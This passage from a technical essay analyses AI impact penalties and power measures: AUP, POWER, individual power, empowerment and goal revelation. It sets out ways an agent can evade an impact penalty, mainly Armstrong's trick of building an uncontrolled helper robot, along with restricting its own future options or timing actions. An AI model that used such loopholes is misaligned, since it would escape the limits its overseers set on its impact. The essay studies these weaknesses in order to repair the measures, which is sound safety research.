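Turner answered that a person's possible actions are hard to specify, while the robot's are already listed. He also argued that the robot's ability gives a lower bound on what people can still get. If the robot can still keep the vase whole and its owner can still redirect it, the owner can have a whole vase by giving the order. He added that a robot's score won't always match a person's, since the robot might, for instance, be able to drink more coffee per minute. In his post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, he advises readers to predict the penalty from their own sense of impact and then adjust for differences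 between themselves and the agent.

The bound depends on the owner's control over the robot. A robot could put the vase on a shelf that only it can reach without losing any attainable utility. The owner loses little if the robot obeys them, but otherwise loses the vase. Turner agreed with Filan that AUP implicitly assumes that people can correct the agent.

Even with an obedient robot, the penalty depends on what the robot could do next, which may not be what it will do. Filan described an example from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues in which a robot opens the front door to go out, letting in wind that will break a vase unless the door is shut. Suppose the robot has one step in which to shut it. Its attainable utility for keeping the vase whole is 10 both before and just after it opens the door, since a robot devoted to the vase would shut the door at once. Opening the door therefore incurs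 no penalty on this goal. Once the door is open, doing nothing gives 1 and shutting it gives 10, so shutting it incurs a penalty of 9. If the robot walks off instead, the vase breaks and the robot receives no penalty on this goal.

Comparing longer stretches of time doesn't help much. Turner, who had no clean solution, said the robot would then be penalized for opening the door, because the vase would break if the robot did nothing more, and could be penalized again for shutting it.

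### A helper that doesn't count

Stuart Armstrong found a more serious gap of the same kind. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), he describes a robot whose goal is for any robot to press a blue button. The penalty depends on one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot presses a red button. The red button is eight moves away, so with γ = 0.9 the robot's attainable utility for it is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Parts for a second robot are nearby.

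Under AUP's usual comparison with doing nothing at each step, the first robot can assemble the helper without penalty. It programs the helper to wait two turns and then do whatever the first robot wants. Throughout the assembly, the first robot's quickest way to press the red button is still to walk there, so its attainable utility doesn't change. Afterwards, the first robot does nothing for ever, which by definition incurs no penalty, and the helper is free to do anything.

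Comparing against a world in which the robot had never acted is stricter. If the penalty applies to gains in ability, the robot must stay at least eight squares from the red button. The only route to the blue button that does this takes 28 turns, so pressing the blue button is worth about 0.05. The direct route takes nine turns and is worth about 0.39, but it passes close to the red button.

The robot can build a helper and send it along the direct route. When the helper is one move from the red button, it could collect a reward worth 0.9. The first robot, still at its starting point, has an attainable utility of 0.43, and the penalty is 0. Building the helper is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty itself.

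The trick works because attainable utility is the maximum over one agent's policies. As in Stavrianos's definition of POWER for games, everyone else's behaviour is fixed and counts as part of the environment. A powerful helper that follows its own program therefore counts as a change in the first robot's environment. Armstrong calls such penalties "indexical", a term for expressions like "I" whose meaning depends on who uses them.

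The first robot has to give up control of the helper for this to work. If it could shout "go south" and the helper would obey, the first robot could have the red button pressed in one turn, and its attainable utility would rise to 0.9. The helper also has to stay off the red button. If the direct route crossed the button, the first robot could collect the reward by waiting, so its attainable utility would rise as the helper approached. The penalty therefore still discourages the helper from pressing the red button, but no longer limits the helper's ability to press it.

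Armstrong finds that, at least under the stricter comparison, a helper lets the agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. If the robot had to give its legs to the helper, it could no longer reach the red button and would be penalized for the loss unless the helper stayed ready to take orders. In an earlier post, *Appendix*, he describes a related trick in which a powerful helper stands ready to serve the robot if it ever asks. The robot never asks, but being able to ask is enough to control the penalty.

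The helper isn't essential either. Armstrong claims that, in general, an agent can evade any penalty based on its future options by restricting those options. For example, a robot that can stop itself from turning while it walks can go straight past the red button without penalty, because it could not turn aside to press it at any point on the way. The agent has chosen which policies the maximum ranges over, even though optimal value is supposed to be independent of the agent's choices about how to plan.

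### Repairing the measure

An obvious repair is to add the helper's attainable utility to the penalty. Armstrong objects that this requires a way to identify helpers in advance. The robot might send a mindless machine that only goes straight, or roll a boulder past the red button. The machine's programming keeps it from turning south, as momentum does for the boulder, so it is hard to say why "what could it have done?" has an answer for only one of them.

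One commenter on Armstrong's post considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing and penalising the agent's ability outright. He thought this would give the agent an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a person from a helper. Turner disagreed for worlds the agent can observe completely, but thought the idea decent for worlds it can't.

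Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own main goal and penalising only increases in its ability to achieve it. He reasoned that an agent seeks power to do better at its goal, so penalising that ability should leave little to exploit. Armstrong replied that the agent could time the building of a helper so that its attainable utility was the same whether it finished the helper or paused. Once the helper existed, doing nothing would again incur no penalty. Turner largely agreed that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could undermine the method.

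A commenter on Turner's 2020 talk contrasted two other ways to score an action. One is by how well an ideal maximiser that then replaced the agent could achieve a wide variety of goals. The other is by how well the agent expects it would do if given those goals.

Scoring an ideal maximiser, as in the original definition, keeps the penalty independent of the agent's skill, so an agent can't lower its score by being ignorant. But an ideal maximiser may already be able to do almost anything from almost anywhere. The prisoner facing the firing squad might have a POWER of about 0.99. Release would then barely raise it, and a penalty on that gain would be tiny.

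An ideal maximiser would also find any way of taking over the helper, such as a flaw in its software, and the helper's abilities would then count towards the score. That makes the loophole harder to use in a complicated world, since the helper would have to be secure against every possible message. This doesn't matter in Armstrong's grid, where the helper ignores the first robot.

Scoring what the agent expects to do suits the prisoner example better, and AUP's learned values already come close to this. The commenter applies it to an agent considering a step towards a button that would make it omnipotent. At γ = 0.9, each step towards the button raises an ideal maximiser's attainable utility by about 11%, if the button is the best route to every goal. An agent that predicts its own behaviour would reason that if it takes the first step it will probably take the rest, so it would incur most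 of the penalty at the start. But the commenter notes that if the first step is also on the way to the agent's ordinary task, the agent may expect the penalty to deter it from going further, so it would incur little penalty for that step.

This version has the weaknesses of any self-assessment. An agent isn't penalized for acquiring a tool it doesn't yet know how to use, even though it may learn later. The calculation is also circular, because the penalty and the agent's future actions depend on each other. The commenter thought a suitable logic could resolve this.

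Neither score closes Armstrong's loophole. An ideal maximiser in the first robot's place would need eight turns to reach the red button, and the first robot expects to need eight too. The helper is next to the button and needs only one turn, but neither score counts this because the helper isn't in the first robot's place.

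## Can a power score be split into affordance and capability?

An evaluator who can score both an ideal maximiser and the actual agent in the same state could subtract the agent's score from the maximiser's. The maximiser's score, POWER, would measure the affordances, and the difference would measure the capability the agent lacks. The agent's score, suboptimal POWER, can never exceed POWER, so the difference is never negative, and it is zero for an agent that plans perfectly. The subtraction makes sense at any single state, but problems arise when the evaluator wants the difference to describe the agent across states, or wants to divide a change in the agent's score between a move to a new state and better planning.

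### One agent, several shortfalls

Turner and colleagues' environment in which two endings can be reached only through rare actions is a useful test. An agent can reach endings A and B from the left state, and C, D and E from the right state. The partly informed agent knows everything except how to reach C and D. The table also includes an agent that knows everything except how to reach B. As before, the agents are very patient and the rewards are independent and uniform.

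| | Start | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Shortfall of the agent that can't find C or D | 1/12 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Shortfall of the agent that can't find B | 1/30 | 1/6 | 0 |

The partly informed agent knows the same things in all three states, but its shortfall varies from 0 to 1/4. Not knowing about C and D causes no shortfall on the left, because neither ending is available there. Dividing instead of subtracting doesn't remove this variation, because the agent achieves all of the available POWER on the left, 90% at the start and two-thirds on the right.

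It's also unclear which of the two agents is more capable. One does better on the left and the other on the right, just as a chess player who has studied openings may beat or lose to one who has studied endgames, depending on the position. An evaluator could average each agent's shortfall over many states, but would have to decide how much weight to give each state. Universal intelligence requires the same choice for environments.

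### Dividing a gain between place and planner

Suppose an engineer moves the partly informed agent from the left state to the right state and also tells it how to reach C and D. Its score rises from 2/3 to 3/4, a gain of 1/12. An evaluator can make the changes one at a time to find out how much of the gain comes from the move and how much from the new information.

| Order of changes | Planner's share | Place's share | Total |
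|---|---|---|---|
| Planner first, then place | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Place first, then planner | 1/4 | −1/6 | 1/12 |
| Average of the two orders | 1/8 | −1/24 | 1/12 |

If the engineer supplies the knowledge first, the agent's score doesn't change, because the agent is still on the left. The move then adds 1/12. If the engineer moves the agent first, its score drops by 1/6, because E is the only ending it can find on the right. The knowledge then adds 1/4. So, depending on the order, the agent's location accounts for either the whole gain of 1/12 or a loss of 1/6 that the knowledge more than offsets.

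The move from left to right and the gain in knowledge interact, so each adds 1/4 more to the score if the other has already happened. If the changes happened one after the other, an evaluator could follow that order. But two agents with the same knowledge, in the same state, could then get different breakdowns of the same score because of their different pasts.

Averaging over the two orders treats place and planner alike, and the shares still add up to the total. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The planner's share of 1/8 is the partly informed agent's average shortfall over the two states. The place's share of −1/24 is the average of the partly informed agent's loss of 1/6 from the move and the optimal agent's gain of 1/12, so it isn't the change that any agent in the example experiences.

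The average also depends on which agents the evaluator compares. An agent that acts at random scores 1/2 in both states, so moving it doesn't change its score. If the engineer had started with this agent and turned it into the optimal one, the place's average share would have been +1/24. The same move therefore counts as a loss in one comparison and a gain in the other.

Switching to a different scale, such as logarithms or percentages, doesn't make it possible to split the score. If the score on some scale were a number for the place plus a number for the planner, changing the planner would shift the scores of both places by the same amount, so every planner would rank the places in the same order. But the partly informed agent does better on the left and the optimal agent does better on the right. The same argument rules out such a scale whenever two planners rank places differently.

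### What the ceiling still tells an evaluator

POWER remains an upper limit on what any planner can achieve with a given interface and goal distribution, and it passes the replacement test because swapping the planner doesn't change it. Knowing both this limit and the agent's score helps an evaluator predict what would raise the score. On the left, the partly informed agent is already at the limit, so learning more won't raise its score unless it moves or its situation changes. On the right, learning could raise its score by 1/4.

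Low ceilings are much more informative than high ones. A permanent dead end has a POWER of 1/2, so no agent can do better there, however capable it is. The partly informed agent already scores 2/3 on the left, so it would be better off there than in a dead end, whatever it might learn later. A high ceiling means only that some possible planner could do well.

### Individual power

Another approach is to put a model of the agent's behaviour into the score from the start. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham do this for humans in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They begin with a person's capability for each goal, which is the discounted probability that the person, acting as the model predicts, would attain it if they were pursuing it. They combine the capabilities into *individual power*:

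Individual power(s) = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of C(s, g)^ζ

C(s, g) is the person's capability for goal g at state s, and ζ sets how much the score favours reliable success. Someone who can attain any of four goals with certainty has 2 bits of individual power. If every C is 0, the score is minus infinity.

This measure produces the same reversal as suboptimal POWER. If the goals are the five endings in Turner and colleagues' environment, both agents have 1 bit on the left, but on the right the partly informed agent has 0 bits and the optimal agent has about 1.58.

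Heitzig and Potham describe a case in which the reversal comes from imperfect choice instead of missing knowledge. A robot decides how many options to offer a person, each leading to a different outcome, and every outcome is a possible goal. The person usually picks the option they want but sometimes picks another by mistake. If they are w times as likely to pick the wanted option as any particular other one, the number of options that gives them the most individual power, ignoring discounting, is about (w − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, this is 9 options for w = 10 and 49 for w = 50.

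| Person | Individual power with 9 options | With 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| w = 10 | 1.5 bits | −0.2 bits |
| w = 50 | 2.7 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Never makes a mistake | 3.2 bits | 6.6 bits |

A negative score means less power than someone who is certain to attain exactly one goal. The longer menu is worse for the first person and better for the other two, so an evaluator can't determine how much the menu is worth without specifying who is choosing from it. The result depends on ζ. When ζ is 1, a longer menu always gives more individual power, because the extra goals outweigh the extra mistakes.

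An earlier version of this work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, models the person in more detail. The person follows a habit with some probability and otherwise makes a noisy choice that favours better actions. They may be wrong about what other people will do, and they assume the robot will take the worst action its commitments allow. The robot then calculates how often the person would really succeed, which may differ from what the person expects.

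In this model, how rationally a person chooses can vary with the state. The two researchers point out that this gives a robot trying to empower people a reason to steer them towards states where they choose well. This further blurs the line between affordance and capability. If someone plans badly in a noisy room and well in a quiet one, the quiet improves their planning, but it is also something the room offers.

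### From individual power to empowerment

Individual power can exceed empowerment, although both are measured in bits. The badly wired lamp, which goes against its switch one time in ten, has an empowerment of about 0.53 bits. A person whose goal is either light or darkness attains it 90% of the time, so with ζ at 1 their individual power is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a fully rational person making a single choice, individual power with ζ at 1 is never below empowerment if every outcome is a goal. They add that this doesn't hold in general for a boundedly rational person. Someone who flips the switch at random attains each goal half the time, so their individual power is 0 bits. Since individual power can be above or below empowerment, the difference between them can't be a shortfall.

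Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a different connection, through a quantity they call *goal revelation*. Suppose an observer knows how a person would act for each of N goals and considers all of them equally likely. The observer then watches the sequence of states that follows. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and that sequence, or how many bits the observer learns about the goal on average. It is 0 if the person acts the same way whatever their goal, and it can't exceed log₂ N. The result is a chain of inequalities:

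Floor(s) ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to states ≤ empowerment

The floor is a number calculated from individual power, and it rises as individual power rises. With e standing for 1 − 2^(individual power)/N, and h(e) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e:

Floor(s) = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1)

If e is above (N − 1)/N, the rate at which random guesses are wrong, the floor is 0.

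Revelation can't be below the floor because an observer can guess that the person's goal was whichever one they attained. This guess is right whenever the person succeeds, provided that no sequence of states can satisfy two goals, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume. If people usually attain their goals, the observer is usually right, so the evidence must be informative. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns the maximum error rate, e, into a minimum amount of information.

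Revelation can't exceed the directed information because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Feedback from states to actions makes this harder to prove. Suppose the states are pure noise, and the person's only action is to report whether the first state matched their goal. An observer learns nothing about the goal from the states alone, but may learn it from the states and the report together. The usual theorem about information passing along a chain doesn't cover such cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use *directed information*, which measures how much the actions so far reveal about each new state beyond what the earlier states already revealed. In the example it is zero, because the report doesn't affect the states.

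The last inequality holds because empowerment, in the version that covers the whole sequence of states and lets the person react, is the maximum directed information over every way of choosing actions. The person's actual behaviour is one of those ways, so it can't produce more.

For the faulty lamp, all four quantities are about 0.53 bits. The person's individual power can be higher, at 0.85 bits, because the chain limits the floor and not individual power.

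### Why the gap isn't missing skill

The gap between empowerment and revelation consists of capacity that the person's behaviour leaves unused and influence that their goal doesn't explain, such as random variation from exploring or making mistakes. Splitting the gap this way doesn't separate affordance from capability, because an agent that pursues its goals perfectly can leave most of the channel's capacity unused.

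In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example with a board of switches, the person has about 3.7 bits of empowerment over three steps when the robot enables the controls that lead to four outcomes. If those outcomes are the person's possible goals, they can attain each one with certainty, and revelation is 2 bits, its maximum. The remaining 1.7 bits come from choices about timing, which don't affect any of the goals. The gap between empowerment and revelation would be the same for a more skilled person.

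If the robot instead enables the seven switches, empowerment rises to 9 bits, but the switches have nothing to do with the person's goals, so the person can't attain any goal and revelation is 0. A robot maximising empowerment would choose the switches whenever there are more of them than possible goals, and its preference for them grows without limit as more are added. With 1,000 switches, the person would have about 30 bits of empowerment and still couldn't attain any goal.

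Revelation can also be high when attainment is zero. Suppose a person has two possible goals and attains either one 90% of the time, and failures look the same whatever the goal. Revelation is 0.9 bits and the floor is about 0.53. Someone then rewires the controls so that pursuing one goal produces the other. The person now never attains their goal, and the floor drops to 0. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still work out the goal from the outcome, so revelation remains 0.9 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit earlier researchers with noticing a version of this, in which shuffling the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change the information from a user's commands to the next state.

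The rewired controls are an extreme case of interaction between place and planner. The table gives the probability that the person attains their goal.

| | Person trusts the labels | Person expects the labels to be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal wiring | 0.9 | 0 |
| Swapped wiring | 0 | 0.9 |

A person who trusts the labels on swapped controls always fails. Fixing the wiring raises their chance of success to 0.9, and so does telling them about the swap. But if both happen, the chance is 0 again, because the person corrects for a swap that no longer exists. Averaging each change's effect over the two possible orders gives each a share of 0, although either one alone would raise the chance to 0.9.

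### Estimating revelation from records

The floor applies only when goals can't be satisfied together, and calculating it requires a model of what people would do for goals they may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor that allows goals to overlap. It uses two figures that an operator could take from a system's logs, which are how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many of the N goals an interaction satisfies on average, whether or not anyone wanted them.

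With four goals, a 90% success rate and an average of one satisfied goal per interaction, this floor is about 1.37 bits. The paper suggests using it to monitor how much power the users of a deployed AI system retain, as a check against gradual disempowerment. It warns against training a system on the figure, because using a measurement as a reward corrupts it.

The figure can mislead even when used as a monitor. With the same four goals and a success rate of 0, the floor is still about 0.42 bits, because seeing which goal an interaction satisfied rules it out as the goal the person had. An operator therefore also has to check that people attain their goals more often than chance would predict.

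### How often the measures agree

The switch board and the rewired controls are designed to make the measures diverge. To compare the measures in environments without such designs, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses once among eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Every outcome is a possible goal, and the person always picks the action most likely to produce the one they want. ζ is 1 and there is no discounting.

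The chain held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, of which 0.497 was revelation, and the average floor was 0.274. Average individual power was 1.228 bits, more than twice the average empowerment, which is further evidence that empowerment can't be a ceiling on individual power.

Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Ranking states by the floor is nearly the same as ranking them by individual power, since one rises with the other. The paper compares this rate of agreement to a coin flip, which somewhat understates the agreement, because two unrelated scores would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also often small. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for revelation.

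Within an environment, the average rank correlation (1 means an identical order) was 0.75 between empowerment and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. Agreement fell in larger environments. With three outcomes and four actions, the correlation was 0.86 between empowerment and revelation and 0.69 between revelation and the floor. With eight outcomes and twelve actions, these fell to 0.70 and 0.56.

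The simulated person never makes a mistake, so the measures disagree because they count different things, not because the person lacks skill. The observer usually couldn't identify the person's goal. Of the 2.32 bits of initial uncertainty, 1.69 remained because different actions could lead to the same outcome, and 0.14 because two goals sometimes called for the same action. In a third of the states, at least one pair of goals had the same best action. An evaluator who saw a person act identically for two such goals might suspect a lack of skill, but no one could do better in those states.

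This test makes agreement between the measures more likely. Every outcome matters to some goal and no controls are miswired, so the two problems from the designed examples cannot arise. Real interfaces probably have many effects that nobody cares about, and I expect the measures to diverge more there.

### When the agent's policy contains the environment

The attempted split also treats affordance and capability as separate ingredients, one in the world and one in the agent. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) complicates this. The theorem concerns an agent that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, much like Turner's function pol. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the eastern end of the corridor, then the western end, then the middle, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number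 of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect planner has a δ of 0. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an outsider can estimate it from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

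The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the corridor robot's steps fail one time in ten. The tester lets the robot choose between aiming for at most k successes in its next 20 attempts to step right from the middle square and aiming for more than k, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot picks the likelier goal. As the tester raises k, the robot's choice switches at around 18, so the tester can estimate the chance of a successful step at about 0.9.

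If the robot handles goals with up to 101 subgoals and has a δ of 0.1, the error for this probability is at most about 0.045. With a δ of 0.9, which allows the robot to succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect planner, the error is at most about 0.13, and this bound drops to about 0.013 if the robot handles goals with up to 10,001 subgoals. An agent therefore can't be good at long tasks unless its policy encodes how its world works.

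The transition probabilities also determine POWER, once someone has chosen the goal distribution and the discount rate. So a tester who had never seen the corridor could question a competent robot and calculate the approximate POWER of every square. When an agent performs near the ceiling, its capability includes a description of its affordances, but that description is specific to one environment. If engineers reversed the robot's motors, the same policy would send it the wrong way.

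A defender of the distinction can correctly reply that erasing the robot's knowledge lowers its suboptimal POWER but leaves its POWER unchanged, just as burning a map closes no roads, even if the map contained all the information needed to calculate the distances between towns. Affordance and capability are therefore different things, but they aren't independent quantities, because how useful a map is depends on which roads exist.

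### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires a finite world where the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't apply directly to an environment with permanent endings. It would apply if Turner and colleagues' five endings each led back to the start. The partly informed agent would have no chance of reaching C, which a perfect planner reaches every time, so its δ would be 1. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about what the agent's policy encodes. To do better, the agent would have to learn the rare action, which is the same knowledge that is worth 0 on the left and 1/4 on the right.

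The guarantee covers the worst case, and agents that fail some goals may still reveal a lot about their environment. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), another version of the same work, reports tests on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, but a simplified form of the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

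The result requires planning over several steps. An agent that only pursues goals it can achieve with its next action can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. It only has to know which action is best for each goal, and the same action can be best under many different probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and agents that act partly at random. For random agents, δ has to be below 1/2, because an agent that flips a coin to choose between two complementary bets wins half the time, provided that it can carry out the attempts. Even the better bet can't win more than 100% of the time, so the coin-flipper does at least half as well as possible without knowing which bet is likelier to win. Cifuentes also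 shows that a smaller set of goals is enough, so less general agents must encode their environment too.

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model of the world, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent might also know its world well but plan badly, in which case the method could miss what it knows.

They also describe a variant that assumes the agent plans nearly optimally given its beliefs, true or not, and recovers the agent's own model. This suggests dividing the shortfall further into the parts due to false beliefs and to poor planning. The agent that trusted the swapped labels on its two-button panel scored 1/3 where 2/3 was possible. If it could return to the panel and press again, so that the theorem applied, the method would recover a model with the rooms swapped, and the evaluator could attribute the whole shortfall to false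 beliefs.

But the evaluator has to assume the agent plans well to reach that conclusion. An agent that had the right beliefs but always headed for the other room would press the same buttons.
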